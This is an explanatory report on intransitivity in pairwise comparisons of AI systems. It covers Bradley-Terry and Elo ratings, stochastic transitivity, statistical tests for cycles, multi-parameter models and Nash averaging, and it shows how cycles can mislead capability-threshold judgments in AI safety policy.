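# Intransitivity in pairwise capability comparisons and what it means for capability thresholds

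## Comparing AI systems in pairs, and what transitivity requires

A pairwise comparison is a test that sets two AI systems against each other and records which does better. The two may play chess, argue opposite sides of a debate, or answer the same question for a person who then votes for one of the answers. Evaluators run many such contests and turn the results into a ranking. They usually assume that the results are transitive, meaning that if system A beats B, and B beats C, then A should beat C. Sometimes C beats A instead, which makes the results intransitive. Intransitivity matters for AI policy because developers and legislators attach safety duties to levels of capability, and some of their rules depend on whether one system is more capable than another.

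### Votes, games and win rates

The best-known source of pairwise comparisons between language models is Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor types a prompt and gets two answers side by side, from models that the site picks and labels only "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can keep chatting before voting, and can choose either model, call a tie, or reject both answers as bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations cannot sway it.

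Chatbot Arena asks visitors to choose between two answers rather than give each a mark out of ten. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that it is hard to set one consistent grading standard for so many different voters. Two visitors might give the same answer different marks, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. Comparison also works where no answer key exists, as with a request for a poem or for advice, and it is the only kind of result a two-player game produces. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at more than 3 million by April 2025. Other groups have since copied the format. *DSArena* (2026) applies it to data analysis and lists earlier versions for code completion and scientific questions.

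The simplest summary of such data is the win rate, the share of its contests that a system wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Evaluators can compute it against a single opponent (A wins 64 of 100 games against B) or over all opponents. The overall rate is easiest to interpret after a round-robin tournament, in which every system meets every other equally often, because all have then faced the same opposition. But n systems form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten systems and 1,225 for fifty. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a full round-robin becomes too expensive for large fields, so evaluators compare only some of the pairs. A global ranking then requires at least that some chain of comparisons link every system to every other. Chatbot Arena steers votes towards closely matched models, where the outcome is most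 uncertain.

When systems face different opponents, the raw win rate misleads, because a weak system can win often against weaker ones. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, therefore also reports a score from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent.

### One strength number per system

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model that gives each system one strength number and predicts win rates from the differences between those numbers. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, in work on chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

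P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp(x) stands for the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal strengths give a probability of one half. As a pulls ahead of b the probability climbs towards 1 without reaching it. The formula is easier to handle in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing: the odds that A beats B are exp(a − b). Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A is a 2 to 1 favourite over B, and B a 2 to 1 favourite over C, the model makes A a 4 to 1 favourite over C.

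Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the predictions. The analyst therefore fixes the scale by convention, such as setting one system's strength to zero.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are the same strengths on a different scale. On that scale a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, which gives

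P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. To convert a Bradley-Terry strength into Elo points one multiplies it by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adds whatever constant the rating list uses. A 100-point lead means odds of 10 to the power 0.25, or about 1.78 to 1, and so a win rate of about 64%. A 200-point lead means about 76% and a 400-point lead about 91%.

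"Elo" is also the name of the procedure chess federations use to adjust two players' ratings after each game. Chatbot Arena first published scores of that kind. It later switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model because, according to Chiang and colleagues, the fitted numbers are better for statistical estimation.

### Why one number cannot hold a cycle

A relation is transitive if, whenever A stands in it to B and B stands in it to C, A also stands in it to C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "mother of" is not. A cycle is a set of results that runs in a circle, such as A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Tversky (1969) notes in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that a numerical scale can always give the better option the higher number only if "better than" is transitive. For a finite set of options, transitivity is also sufficient for such a scale to exist.

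It may seem obvious that "beats" is transitive, but a small change in a relation can destroy the property. Poddiakov (2018), in *Intransitive Machines*, gives the example of pencils. "Longer than" is transitive among single pencils. Now form teams of pencils and match every pencil of one team against every pencil of another. The relation "longer more often than" can run in a circle. The statistician Bradley Efron designed four dice that behave this way:

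- blue: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- yellow: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- red: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- green: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

The blue die rolls higher than the yellow die two times in three, yellow beats red at the same rate, red beats green, and green beats blue. The dice have no hidden properties, only the rolls are random, and rolling more times will not remove the cycle.

No Bradley-Terry model can describe such a set. If A beats B more than half the time, the formula requires a > b, and if B beats C more than half the time, it requires b > c. Then a > c, so the model must predict that A beats C more than half the time, whatever the data show. The same argument rules out every other model that gives each system one number and makes the system with the higher number the favourite. Fang and colleagues explain the limit by noting that n systems have n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates, while the model has only n −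 1 numbers to adjust. For fifty systems, 49 numbers would have to reproduce 1,225 win rates.

Rating software will still return ratings when the results contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win rate of two thirds over the same number of games. The best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, so someone who saw only the ratings would not know that each system usually beats one rival and usually loses to the other. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that when many systems are compared and the results contain many short cycles, fitting ratings this way can produce unstable or distorted rankings.

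### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

The better system does not win every game, so transitivity for win rates has to allow for chance. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) describes weak stochastic transitivity, one of the least demanding of several versions that do. It holds if, whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. This requires an order among the systems but doesn't restrict how far the win rates are from one half.

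Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the larger of two other rates, A's against B and B's against C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains this condition by placing the three systems on one line, where the distance from A to C cannot be smaller than either of the two steps between them. A moderate version requires only that A's win rate against C be at least as high as the smaller of the two rates. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than both because A's win rate against B and B's against C determine A's win rate against C exactly.

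Suppose A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, a 100-point Elo lead at each step. Whether these results are transitive depends on how often A beats C.

| A beats C | Fits Bradley-Terry | Strong stochastic transitivity | Weak stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | yes | yes | yes |
| 68% | no | yes | yes |
| 55% | no | no | yes |
| 45% | no | no | no |

The last row shows hard intransitivity, this report's term for a cycle in which each system beats the next more often than not. The two middle rows show soft intransitivity, because they contain no cycle but no single set of ratings reproduces them. These win rates are exact, but rates estimated from a few dozen games can form a cycle by chance. Evaluators therefore need a statistical test before they call a cycle real.

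Soft intransitivity should be expected whenever more than one quality decides the outcome. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with four cars that run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel and rank in the same order for comfort. A buyer always chooses the more economical car if the gap is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise usually chooses the more comfortable one. Suppose the buyer prefers car 1 to car 2 in six cases out of eight, car 3 to car 4 in five out of eight, and car 1 to car 3 in seven out of eight, and always prefers car 2 to car 4 because of the fuel gap. The order of the cars is clear, but no model that gives each car a single strength fits these choices. Such a model would have to give car 1 a larger lead over car 2 than car 3 has over car 4. Adding the difference in strength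 between cars 2 and 3 to both leads shows that car 1's lead over car 3 would then be larger than car 2's lead over car 4, yet the buyer chooses car 2 over car 4 more reliably than car 1 over car 3. The paper also cites several older experiments in which one-number models failed while strong stochastic transitivity mostly held.

How far a leaderboard's order can be trusted depends on which transitivity condition holds. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a full round-robin puts the systems in the right order even if the rating gaps predict the wrong win rates for some pairs. Weak stochastic transitivity does not guarantee the right order. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. There is no cycle, but B's overall win rate is 72% and A's is 51%, so a Bradley-Terry fit to a round-robin will put B first and A second, even though A beats B more often than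 not.

### Three models, three tasks

Dice are an artificial case, but cycles can arise among AI systems simply because different models are good at different things. Here are three imaginary models with their scores on three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Model C | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

A outscores B on tasks 1 and 3, B outscores C on tasks 1 and 2, and C outscores A on tasks 2 and 3. These results form a cycle, and all three models average 70. If a tournament draws one of the tasks at random for each contest, each model beats the next two thirds of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model rates all three as tied. The scores on any single task put the models in a consistent order, and the cycle appears only when models are compared by the number of tasks they win.

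This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who described it for elections in 1785. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example (*Social Choice Theory*), one third of the voters rank three candidates x, y, z, another third rank them y, z, x, and the last third rank them z, x, y. Two thirds of the voters then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, although each voter's own ranking is consistent. In the table, the tasks correspond to the voters: task 1 ranks the models A, B, C, task 2 ranks them B, C, A, and task 3 ranks them C, A, B. The encyclopedia's *Arrow's Theorem* credits Kenneth May with applying the paradox to criteria instead of voters. He used it in 1954 to explain why one person's preferences can form a cycle when their criteria "pull in different directions". *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*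 (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI, with datasets as voters and models as candidates.

The pattern also appears in real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used records of language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to compare the models by accuracy, time taken and length of output, counting less time and shorter output as better. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate and briefer than Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster and briefer than GPT-4. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, time and length measure the resources a model uses, and a model that takes longer is not for that reason less able, so the finding is more relevant to choosing a model to use than to assessing capability.

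A single judge with a sensible rule can produce a cycle, even without a majority count. Tversky imagines an employer who values intelligence most but knows that test scores are imprecise. The employer therefore picks the applicant with the higher IQ if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. If three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126 and six, four and two years of experience, respectively, the first beats the second and the second beats the third on experience, but the third beats the first on IQ. In an experiment with gambles instead of applicants, Tversky selected eight students whose early choices suggested such a rule, and six of them later made choices that violated weak stochastic transitivity.

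Averaging the scores avoids the paradox because it gives each model a single number, and single numbers cannot form a cycle. But the resulting order depends on how the tasks are weighted. With equal weights, the three models in the table tie. If task 1 counts twice, A leads with 75, ahead of B with 70 and C with 65. B leads if task 2 counts twice, and C leads if task 3 does. Someone has to choose the weights, because the scores don't determine which weights are right.

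Averaging ranks instead of scores also avoids cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. Gordienko and her co-authors ranked fifteen models on one MMLU subject by their average rank on the three measures, and Claude-3-Opus finished third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added a sixteenth model, Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude-3-Opus, although neither had changed. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that explains why some drawback is unavoidable. Suppose a rule must turn any possible set of rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking, respect unanimous agreement, and compare two options without regard to a third. The only rules that meet all three conditions let one of the original rankings decide everything.

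The words "any possible set" allow for exceptions. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority comparisons never cycle if an odd number of voters all judge the options along one common line, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. The evidence on whether benchmarks have this structure is mixed. Gordienko and her co-authors checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them the condition held for all 57 subjects.

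### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a safety policy or law calls for stronger safeguards on a model. Many thresholds appear in frontier safety policies, the rules that developers publish for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. For example, a threshold might be the ability to give substantial help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and the safeguards might include tighter security or limits on release.

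The word "threshold" suggests a mark on a scale, with every model either below it or above it, so a threshold seems to require an ordering of models. An ordering could also reduce testing. If model B has crossed the threshold and model A is more capable than B, then A must have crossed it too, and nobody needs to test A. Likewise, a model less capable than one already found safe would need no new assessment. Both inferences hold if "more capable than" is transitive and the threshold lies on the same scale.

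The three imaginary models show where pairwise comparisons can fail. Suppose task 1 measures a dangerous ability and the threshold is a score of 80. If evaluators give task 1 to every model, only A crosses the threshold, and the cycle among the three makes no difference. Suppose instead that they test only B, find it safely below the threshold, and then clear any model that does worse than a cleared one on most tasks. They clear C because it does worse than B, and then A because it does worse than C. But A scores 90 on the dangerous task and would have beaten B in a direct comparison.

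## How a real cycle is told from noise

Three equally strong systems will often appear to form a cycle. Suppose every game is a coin flip and each pair plays an odd number of games, so every pair has a winner. There are eight equally likely sets of winners, and two of them are cycles. In one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and in the other, all three results are reversed. The chance of a cycle is therefore one in four, and playing thousands of games per pair doesn't reduce it.

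Extra games do make false cycles rarer when the systems differ in strength. If A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% and A beats C 60%, the win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model almost exactly and contain no cycle. With one game per pair, the results still form a cycle 24% of the time. With 25 games per pair this falls to about 15%, and with 101 games to about 4%.

Chance produces more cycles when more systems are compared. Ten systems form 120 groups of three, and if all ten are equal, an average of 30 of those groups will form a cycle. Even among seven equal systems, the chance of seeing no cycle is only about 1 in 400. Finding a cycle in a tournament is therefore weak evidence of intransitivity, and cycle counts from Werewolf, a hidden-role game that language models can play, need to be compared with the count expected from chance alone.

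### Counting circular triads

Statisticians call three systems that beat one another in a circle a circular triad. If every pair has a winner, any longer cycle contains a circular triad, so a field with no circular triads has a perfect order. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith used this fact in 1940 to define a coefficient of consistency. With n systems and T circular triads it equals

1 − 24T / (n³ − n) if n is odd, and 1 − 24T / (n³ − 4n) if n is even.

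The coefficient is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as n systems can have. Ten systems can have at most 40. If coin flips decide every comparison, they produce 30 on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.25.

*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) works out how the coefficient behaves in large fields where each pair plays once. Its examples show that the coefficient can be low even when the players have a real order. In one, the players have a strict ranking and the better player has a 70% chance of winning each match. About 21% of triples are still circular, compared with 25% for coin flips, and the coefficient is only 0.16. In another, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and the coefficient is about 0.33.

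A coefficient near zero is also ambiguous. Coin flips produce one in a large field, but so does a field divided into three equal groups in which every "rock" beats every "scissors", every "scissors" beats every "paper" and every "paper" beats every "rock". The two cases differ in the share of four-player sets that have a perfect order, which is 37.5% under coin flips and about 46% in the rock-paper-scissors field. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya base a test on this difference, using a theorem that only a coin-flip field has a share of 37.5%.

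They also give a confidence interval for the coefficient, which is the first step towards reporting it honestly. The interval is valid whatever the pattern of win rates. In simulations with 1,000 players, their 95% intervals contained the true value in 93 to 98 runs out of 100. But the theory is for fields that grow without limit, and a leaderboard of fifty models is much smaller than the simulated fields. The interval also describes the field as a whole, so it can't identify which triads are real.

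### Splitting log-odds into ratings and circulation

Counting triads ignores margins, so a 51% win rate counts as much as a 95% one. Log-odds keep the margins. The log-odds of a win rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 0.847 at 70% and −0.847 at 30%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B are simply the difference in strength, a − b. Around a circle these differences cancel:

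(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse, that if the log-odds add up to zero around every circle of compared systems, one set of ratings reproduces all the win rates. For three systems, a sum other than zero means that the results are intransitive in at least the soft sense. They are also intransitive in the hard sense if all three log-odds around the circle have the same sign, so that each system beats the next.

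The Hodge decomposition splits log-odds into a part that ratings explain and a cyclic part. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 60%. The log-odds are 0.847, 0.847 and 0.405, which add up to 2.10. The cyclic part is a third of that sum, or 0.70, for each pair, and ratings explain the rest.

| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds | Part that ratings explain | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
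| A over B | 70% | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| B over C | 70% | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.405 | −0.295 | 0.700 |

The ratings part puts A 0.147 above B and B 0.147 above C, so C is about 0.295 below A. The circulating part accounts for 92% of the sum of the squared entries. In a larger field where every pair has been compared, a system's rating is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of systems. If some pairs have never been compared, there can be a third part, which circulates around longer loops that contain no complete triangle.

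A Bradley-Terry fit to the same results, with equal numbers of games for each pair, puts A about 23 Elo points above B and B about 23 above C. (The decomposition's 0.147 corresponds to 26 points, a slight difference that arises because the decomposition averages log-odds while the Bradley-Terry fit matches total wins.) The fitted ratings predict that A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 53% and A beats C 57%. The true figures are 70%, 70% and 40%.

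Error bars on the ratings would not reveal a cycle. With 10,000 games per pair, the 95% margin on the gap between A and B is about 6 points, so a leaderboard would show three clearly separated systems in the order A, B, C. The margin measures how much the ratings would change if the evaluators repeated the tournament. It shrinks with every extra game, whether or not the ratings describe the results well.

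*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) simulated ten competitors with strong circulation and 20 games per pair. The plain Bradley-Terry model's 95% intervals contained the true log-odds for a pair only 36% of the time. Intervals from a model that allowed for circulation contained them 93% of the time, but were more than twice as wide.

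The ratings also depend on which pairs are compared. If A and C are never compared in the example, the fit puts A 147 points above B and B 147 above C, so it predicts that A would beat C 84% of the time. This matters for a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, which samples some pairs much more than others.

### Tests and the number of games they need

To establish a cycle, an evaluator has to show that all three win rates are above one half, so the number of games needed depends on the closest of the three contests. For C's 60% win rate against A, about 150 games give a four in five chance of ruling out an even contest with a one-sided test at the 5% level. A win rate of 55% requires about 620 games, and 51% requires about 15,500. Circulation is much easier to detect than a cycle because the test can use the sum of the three log-odds. In the example, roughly 25 games per pair would be enough.

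These figures assume that the evaluator chose the three systems before looking at the results. A field of fifty contains 19,600 triples, and if all fifty systems are equal, about five triples will pass all three tests by chance. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists a triple from Chatbot Arena (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy) whose raw win rates violate weak stochastic transitivity. That makes the triple a candidate for a real cycle, but confirming it would take fresh votes or a correction for the number of triples searched.

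Most tests of transitivity assume that an order exists and look for evidence against it, but finding none may only mean that there were too few games. Toyoda's likelihood-ratio test instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails. For each triple, it measures how badly the results fit the closest set of win rates that would break transitivity. If the smallest of these misfits exceeds 4.23, the test accepts at the 5% level that the systems have an order, however many systems there are. If the better system in every pair wins exactly 60% of the games, 106 games per pair are enough; at 55%, 423 are needed. Real results scatter around the true rates, so more games are needed in practice. Toyoda's simulations used 100 to 900 per pair.

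This test is the right one for anyone relying on an ordering, but it has two weaknesses for AI leaderboards. It requires the same number of games for every pair. It also works poorly when contests are close, because a single triple with two near-ties keeps the smallest misfit near zero, and the leading models are often nearly tied. If the test fails to confirm an order, that is not evidence of a cycle.

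Okahara and colleagues take a Bayesian approach. Their intransitive Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a strength and adds a circulating part that starts close to zero and grows only where the data support it. The model estimates a probability for each grade of transitivity, so the evaluator doesn't need separate tests. They applied a version that also uses information about the animals to 10,693 fights among ten canaries, about 240 per pair. Every posterior sample was intransitive, and the circulating part made up 43% of the structure in the log-odds. Nine guanacos, relatives of the llama, had only 503 encounters, about 14 per pair. The estimated probability of weak stochastic transitivity was 63%, which is inconclusive.

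The model scales poorly. For n systems, the circulating part has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 separate quantities, which is 36 for ten systems and 1,176 for fifty, and the computation required rises steeply with that number. The estimates for pairs that were never compared directly are extrapolations.

Rejecting the Bradley-Terry model as a whole takes less data, since every pair contributes evidence. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that with n systems and k games per pair, the smallest average departure a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Doubling the number of systems therefore helps as much as doubling the games per pair. With enough data, such tests nearly always reject. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) applied likelihood-ratio tests to eight real datasets, including one of votes on language models, and rejected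 the model on all eight. But a rejection can come from soft intransitivity alone, or from strengths that change over time, so it is weak evidence of a cycle.

The size of the departure is more informative. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compares direct results on Chatbot Arena with the results implied by shared opponents. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied votes, while their records against the same other models implied 60.3%. In log-odds, the two figures differ by 0.19. If we treat the shared opponents as a single third system, the circulating part is about 0.06 per pair, compared with 0.70 in the worked example. The effect is real but far too small to reverse a winner. Bakshi and colleagues attribute it to the models' similarity. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters who notice those details agree more often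 about which answer is better.

### Cycles that the test conditions create

All these calculations treat games as independent. Two programs that play without randomness will repeat the same game, so a hundred games give no more information than one. The problem is milder for votes. Bakshi and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena votes varied 1.71 times as much as independent coin flips would. Correcting for this cut their test statistic against the Bradley-Terry model from 177.6 to 104. That is still overwhelming evidence against the model, but the same correction would have made a borderline result insignificant.

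Unequal conditions can create a cycle that no number of games will remove. Suppose three equally strong chess programs are tested, and A always has White against B, B always has White against C, and C always has White against A. White has an advantage, so each program beats the next more often than not. Swapping sides between games removes the cycle. Makur and Singh mention home advantage in soccer and cricket as a similar effect, which the plain Bradley-Terry model leaves out.

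Prompts need to be balanced across pairs, as colours do. If people mostly compare A with B on programming, B with C on poetry and C with A on translation, a cycle may appear because each pair was compared on a different task. Bakshi and colleagues reweighted the votes so that each pair had a similar mix of prompts, and their result hardly changed.

Changes over time can have a similar effect. The canary records cover ten months, and the biologist who collected them observed that dominance between males and females could reverse in the breeding season. Okahara and colleagues note that their model adds all the fights together, so some of this change may appear as circulation. Updating a language model between contests would cause the same problem.

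Whether a confirmed cycle counts as an error depends on what the comparisons are for. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, describes work that uses cycles to check experts' reliability, on the assumption that a competent judge should be consistent. It also says that cycles can be systematic when different aspects decide different comparisons. This second interpretation is often more natural for AI systems with uneven skills.

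### Models with more than one number per system

A model needs more than one number per system to describe a real cycle. The best-known model of this kind is the blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed in 2016. It gives each system a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence, each a list of one or more numbers. The log-odds that A beats B depend on the difference between how well A's blade matches B's chest and how well B's blade matches A's chest.

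Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, study the simplest version, in which each system has two numbers, x and y, and

log-odds that A beats B = x_A · y_B − y_A · x_B

This is the Bradley-Terry model with x as the strength when every y equals 1, but it can produce cycles when the y values differ. It reproduces the worked example exactly with A at (0, 1), B at (−0.847, 0) and C at (0.405, −1). For instance, the log-odds that A beats B are 0 × 0 − 1 × (−0.847) = 0.847.

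Those numbers are hard to interpret because they don't show which system is strongest and they aren't unique. Rotating all three points 90 degrees around the origin moves A to (−1, 0), B to (0, −0.847) and C to (1, 0.405) without changing any predicted win rate. Liu and colleagues have a fast method for extracting the single most probable ranking from such a model, which sorts the points by angle. In the example that ranking is A, B, C, which again doesn't show that C usually beats A.

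The two-number model also needs a lot of data to fit well. Liu and colleagues simulated 5,120 fields of 14 systems whose true win rates followed the model exactly. With 4 games per pair, the best two-number description captured only 48% of the observed structure in the log-odds, because most of the rest was noise. With 64 games per pair, it captured 88%. The ranking drawn from this description fell short of the best possible ranking by about fifteen times as much with 4 games as with 64. Even with 4 games, it was better on average than simpler rankings, such as one that counts how many opponents each system beats. Liu and colleagues also examined AI judges' verdicts on groups of seven language models, using five questions at a time. Of 3,600 such sets of verdicts, 34.7% contained a cycle, but five questions are too few to show that any one of those cycles would persist.

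*Inclusion Arena* (2025), which collects votes inside real apps, fitted two numbers per model to its own data and to Chatbot Arena's, using only pairs of models with more than 2,000 comparisons. On Inclusion Arena, the second number was close to 1 for most models, so one rating per model was nearly enough to describe the results. The second number varied more on Chatbot Arena, which leaves more room for cycles.

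Richer versions of the blade-chest model use longer lists of numbers. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, criticise the model for having too many parameters and for a fitting procedure that may not converge on the best solution. Their own model limits the overall complexity of the table of log-odds instead of fixing how many numbers each player gets, and its best fit can always be computed. They tested it on matches that were not used to fit it. It predicted 76.6% of results correctly in the strategy game StarCraft II, against 71.3% for Bradley-Terry, because the extra numbers helped to capture how the game's units counter one another. In men's professional tennis, the extra numbers mostly fitted noise, and it did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry, at 65.2% against 65.8%.

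This kind of comparison on unseen results is the best practical guide to whether a set of systems needs more than one number each, since a model that merely fits chance cycles will predict new games badly. Early results suggest that language models mostly do not need more than one. Bakshi and colleagues tested the blade-chest model on Chatbot Arena votes, along with the general preference model, a related design that Zhang and colleagues developed for training language models on human preferences. Both can represent cycles, but they predicted unseen votes barely better than Bradley-Terry. A correction with four to six extra parameters, based on how closely two language models are related or how similar their answers are, did better than models with hundreds. Most of its gain came from predicting ties, and it barely changed the leaderboard order.

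## Cycles among game-playing agents

Votes on language models have shown little circulation so far, but games can show a great deal because a plan's success depends on what the opponent does. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, since every choice beats one rival and loses to another. StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and can't see most of the map, has a more complex version of this cycle. An early attack beats a player who spends on the economy, a solid defence beats an early attack, and spending on the economy beats a player who puts too much into defence.

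In chess and Go, which have no hidden information, a perfect player would never lose a two-game match with colours swapped. But real players are imperfect, and they have different weaknesses. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Go involving two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and an older program called Zen. One version of AlphaGo relied on a "value network", which estimates who is winning, and the other on a "policy network", which suggests moves.

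| Pairing | Observed win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The cycle depends on Zen's 60% win rate, a margin that takes about 150 games to establish. When the researchers gave each program two extra numbers besides its rating, the model predicted all three favourites correctly. This is limited evidence for the model, because they fitted eight programs at once, and the resulting 24 numbers are nearly enough to match any 28 win rates.

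### The transitive and cyclic parts of a game

The 2018 paper uses the Hodge decomposition to split a finite table of log-odds into ratings and circulation. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, extend the split to every agent that, say, a given neural network could represent. Let φ(v, w) measure how well agent v does against agent w, with zero for an even contest and φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). Log-odds are one such measure. A game is transitive, in their sense, if each agent v has a rating f(v) such that

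φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

and it is cyclic if every agent's average result over all opponents is zero, so that wins against some exactly offset losses to others. Their theorem is that every game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

As with a finite table, f(v) is v's average result against all agents, and subtracting f(v) − f(w) from the result of v against w leaves the cyclic part. Because one agent's gain is always another's loss, the ratings average zero, and so the cyclic part averages zero for every agent.

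When φ is the log-odds, "transitive" here means that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, so even soft intransitivity gives a game a cyclic part. Adding or removing agents changes the averages, and therefore how much of a given result counts as cyclic.

The cyclic part matters for training because many game programs learn by self-play, in which each new version trains against the latest one. If the game is transitive, a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, beating its predecessor each time without any overall improvement. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore trained agents against a mixture of earlier agents. This did much better than self-play in two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources among several battlefields.

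### Nash averaging

An evaluator still needs a way to score agents when none of them is best. The 2018 paper proposes Nash averaging, which scores each agent against a chosen mix of opponents instead of the whole field. The table below adds a weaker system, D, to the three from the earlier worked example, in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. D wins 40% of its games against A and C but only 5% against B. The first four columns of figures give the log-odds that the system in the row beats the system in the column.

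| | A | B | C | D | Ordinary average | Share of mix | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.85 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 40.3% | 0 |
| B | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 2.94 | 0.74 | 19.3% | 0 |
| C | 0.41 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 40.3% | 0 |
| D | −0.41 | −2.94 | −0.41 | 0 | −0.94 | 0% | −0.90 |

An evaluator can treat the comparison as a game in which two managers each secretly pick one system to play for them, at random if they like and with any probabilities. Each manager's payoff is the log-odds that their system wins. The evaluator looks for a mix of systems that no choice by the other manager can beat on average, called a Nash equilibrium.

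An equal mix of A, B and C fails this test. The other manager could send A, which gains more from B than it loses to C, so the mix needs less B. With 19.3% B and 40.3% each of A and C, A gains 0.193 × 0.85 from B and loses 0.403 × 0.41 to C, and the two cancel. B and C also break even, while D does worse and gets no share. When several mixes pass, the method takes the most even one. Each system's Nash average is its average log-odds against this mix.

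The ordinary average puts B well ahead, mostly because B beats D by a wide margin. Nash averaging gives D no weight and rates A, B and C equal. Without D, ordinary averaging puts A 26 Elo points above B. If someone then enters a second copy of C, B ends up 35 points above A, although no system has changed. Nash averaging divides C's weight between the copies and still gives a tie. Any leaderboard that lists several near-identical versions of one model faces this problem with duplicates.

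Small changes in win rates can greatly change the scores this method produces. Suppose A's true win rate against C rose from 49% to 51%, a difference that would take thousands of games to detect. A would then be favored against every other agent, and the mix would consist entirely of A. B's score would fall from 0 to −0.85 even though B's own results were unchanged.

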